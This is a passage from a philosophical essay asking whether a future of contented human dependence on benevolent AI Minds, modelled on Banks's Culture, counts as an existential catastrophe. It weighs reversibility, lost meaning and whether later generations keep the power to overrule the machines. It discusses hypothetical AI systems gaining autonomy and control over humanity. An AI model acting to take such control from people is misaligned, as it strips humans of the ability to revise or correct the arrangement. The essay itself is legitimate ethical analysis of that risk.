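Other writers define existential risk so that welfare hardly matters. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) applies the term to dispositions that would increase a very capable AI's autonomy and its potential to control us, whether or not we would be worse off. The Minds would clearly count. But a definition can't show that something is bad, so anyone who accepts this one still has to explain what is wrong with a benevolent Mind.

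*Existential risk is badly named* points out that many more moral theories condemn extinction and collapse than condemn a future that merely stops improving. That is a good reason to discuss contented dependence separately from extinction and collapse. Grouping it with a nuclear war that kills everyone hides the fact that it is a catastrophe only under a disputed view about value.

### Whether people could go back

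Bostrom's definition also requires the loss to be permanent. People in the Culture can leave whenever they like, although they lose access to its technology. If people in contented dependence could do the same, they could choose harder lives among others who needed them.

A whole society would find it harder to make people useful again. AI could teach anyone surgery, but patients would die if human surgeons took over from better machines, so going back would be wrong. People could take back control of their society's direction with less harm, for example by voting on whether to build cities in space while machines still did the operations. That control might therefore be easier to recover than the meaning that comes from being needed.

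*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses separate numbers for how much effective influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for the probability that they keep or regain meaningful agency. A society that leaves nearly everything to machines might score 0.1 on influence and still have a 99% chance of keeping or regaining its agency, if its members could overrule the machines when they wanted to. On this view, the concern is that people could permanently lose the means to revise decisions, not that AI does what they used to do.

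Being able to go back may not be enough, though. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that has only about a 1% chance of being overthrown before humanity dies out. She thinks this should still count as an existential catastrophe, because what matters is how much value we can expect the future to have. Contented people might likewise have a good way out but almost no chance of using it, because they don't want to.

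People under the dictatorship stay because they can't get out, while contented people stay because they want to. If each generation understood the alternative and chose to remain, it would be more natural to say that people had decided how to use their potential than that something had destroyed it. The welfarist will gladly accept this, but the critic can still think they decided badly, just as a gifted pianist who prefers to watch television wastes her talent without anyone taking it from her.

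### People born into dependence

A surgeon whom AI replaces loses something, but her great-grandson never had it, so nobody has taken it from him. He also can't complain that his life would have been more meaningful without AI, because without it his parents would probably never have met.

Even if he has lost nothing, the world may have lost something. Most people who fear extinction fear it partly because many good lives would never happen, even though people who are never born don't lose anything they had. Someone who counts those missing lives as a reason to prevent extinction can't dismiss missing meaning just because nobody had it first. A welfarist who cares about extinction has a better reply, which is that extinction is terrible because it prevents so much welfare, while under contented dependence that welfare exists and there may be more of it than ever.

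Yudkowsky worries less about people who don't exist yet than about those now alive, who might prefer to remain the main characters. He allows that new minds might have a different emotional make-up and not feel overshadowed by more powerful minds. If the great-grandson were like that, he wouldn't need to be needed, and Yudkowsky's complaint about the Culture would no longer apply to him. A critic would then have to say, as Metz might, that the great-grandson's life contained little to admire even though it suited him perfectly.

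The great-grandson might also lack the power to change the arrangements he was born into, a loss that has little to do with his work. Everyone is born into arrangements that others chose, including a language, borders and a form of government, but people have usually been able to change them, and often have. If the first generation handed control to AI and kept no way to take it back, none of its descendants could revise that decision. In the Culture, children at least grow up to have a vote, and Banks says their education teaches them that earlier generations worked hard for their comfort and that they have to maintain it.

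A welfarist has his own reason to want the great-grandson to keep a say. The first generation might be wrong about what makes people happy, or the machines might be less benevolent than they seemed. But contented dependence is defined so that neither happens. If the great-grandson could be certain of that, he would never have a reason to want to change anything, so the welfarist would see no harm in leaving him unable to do so.
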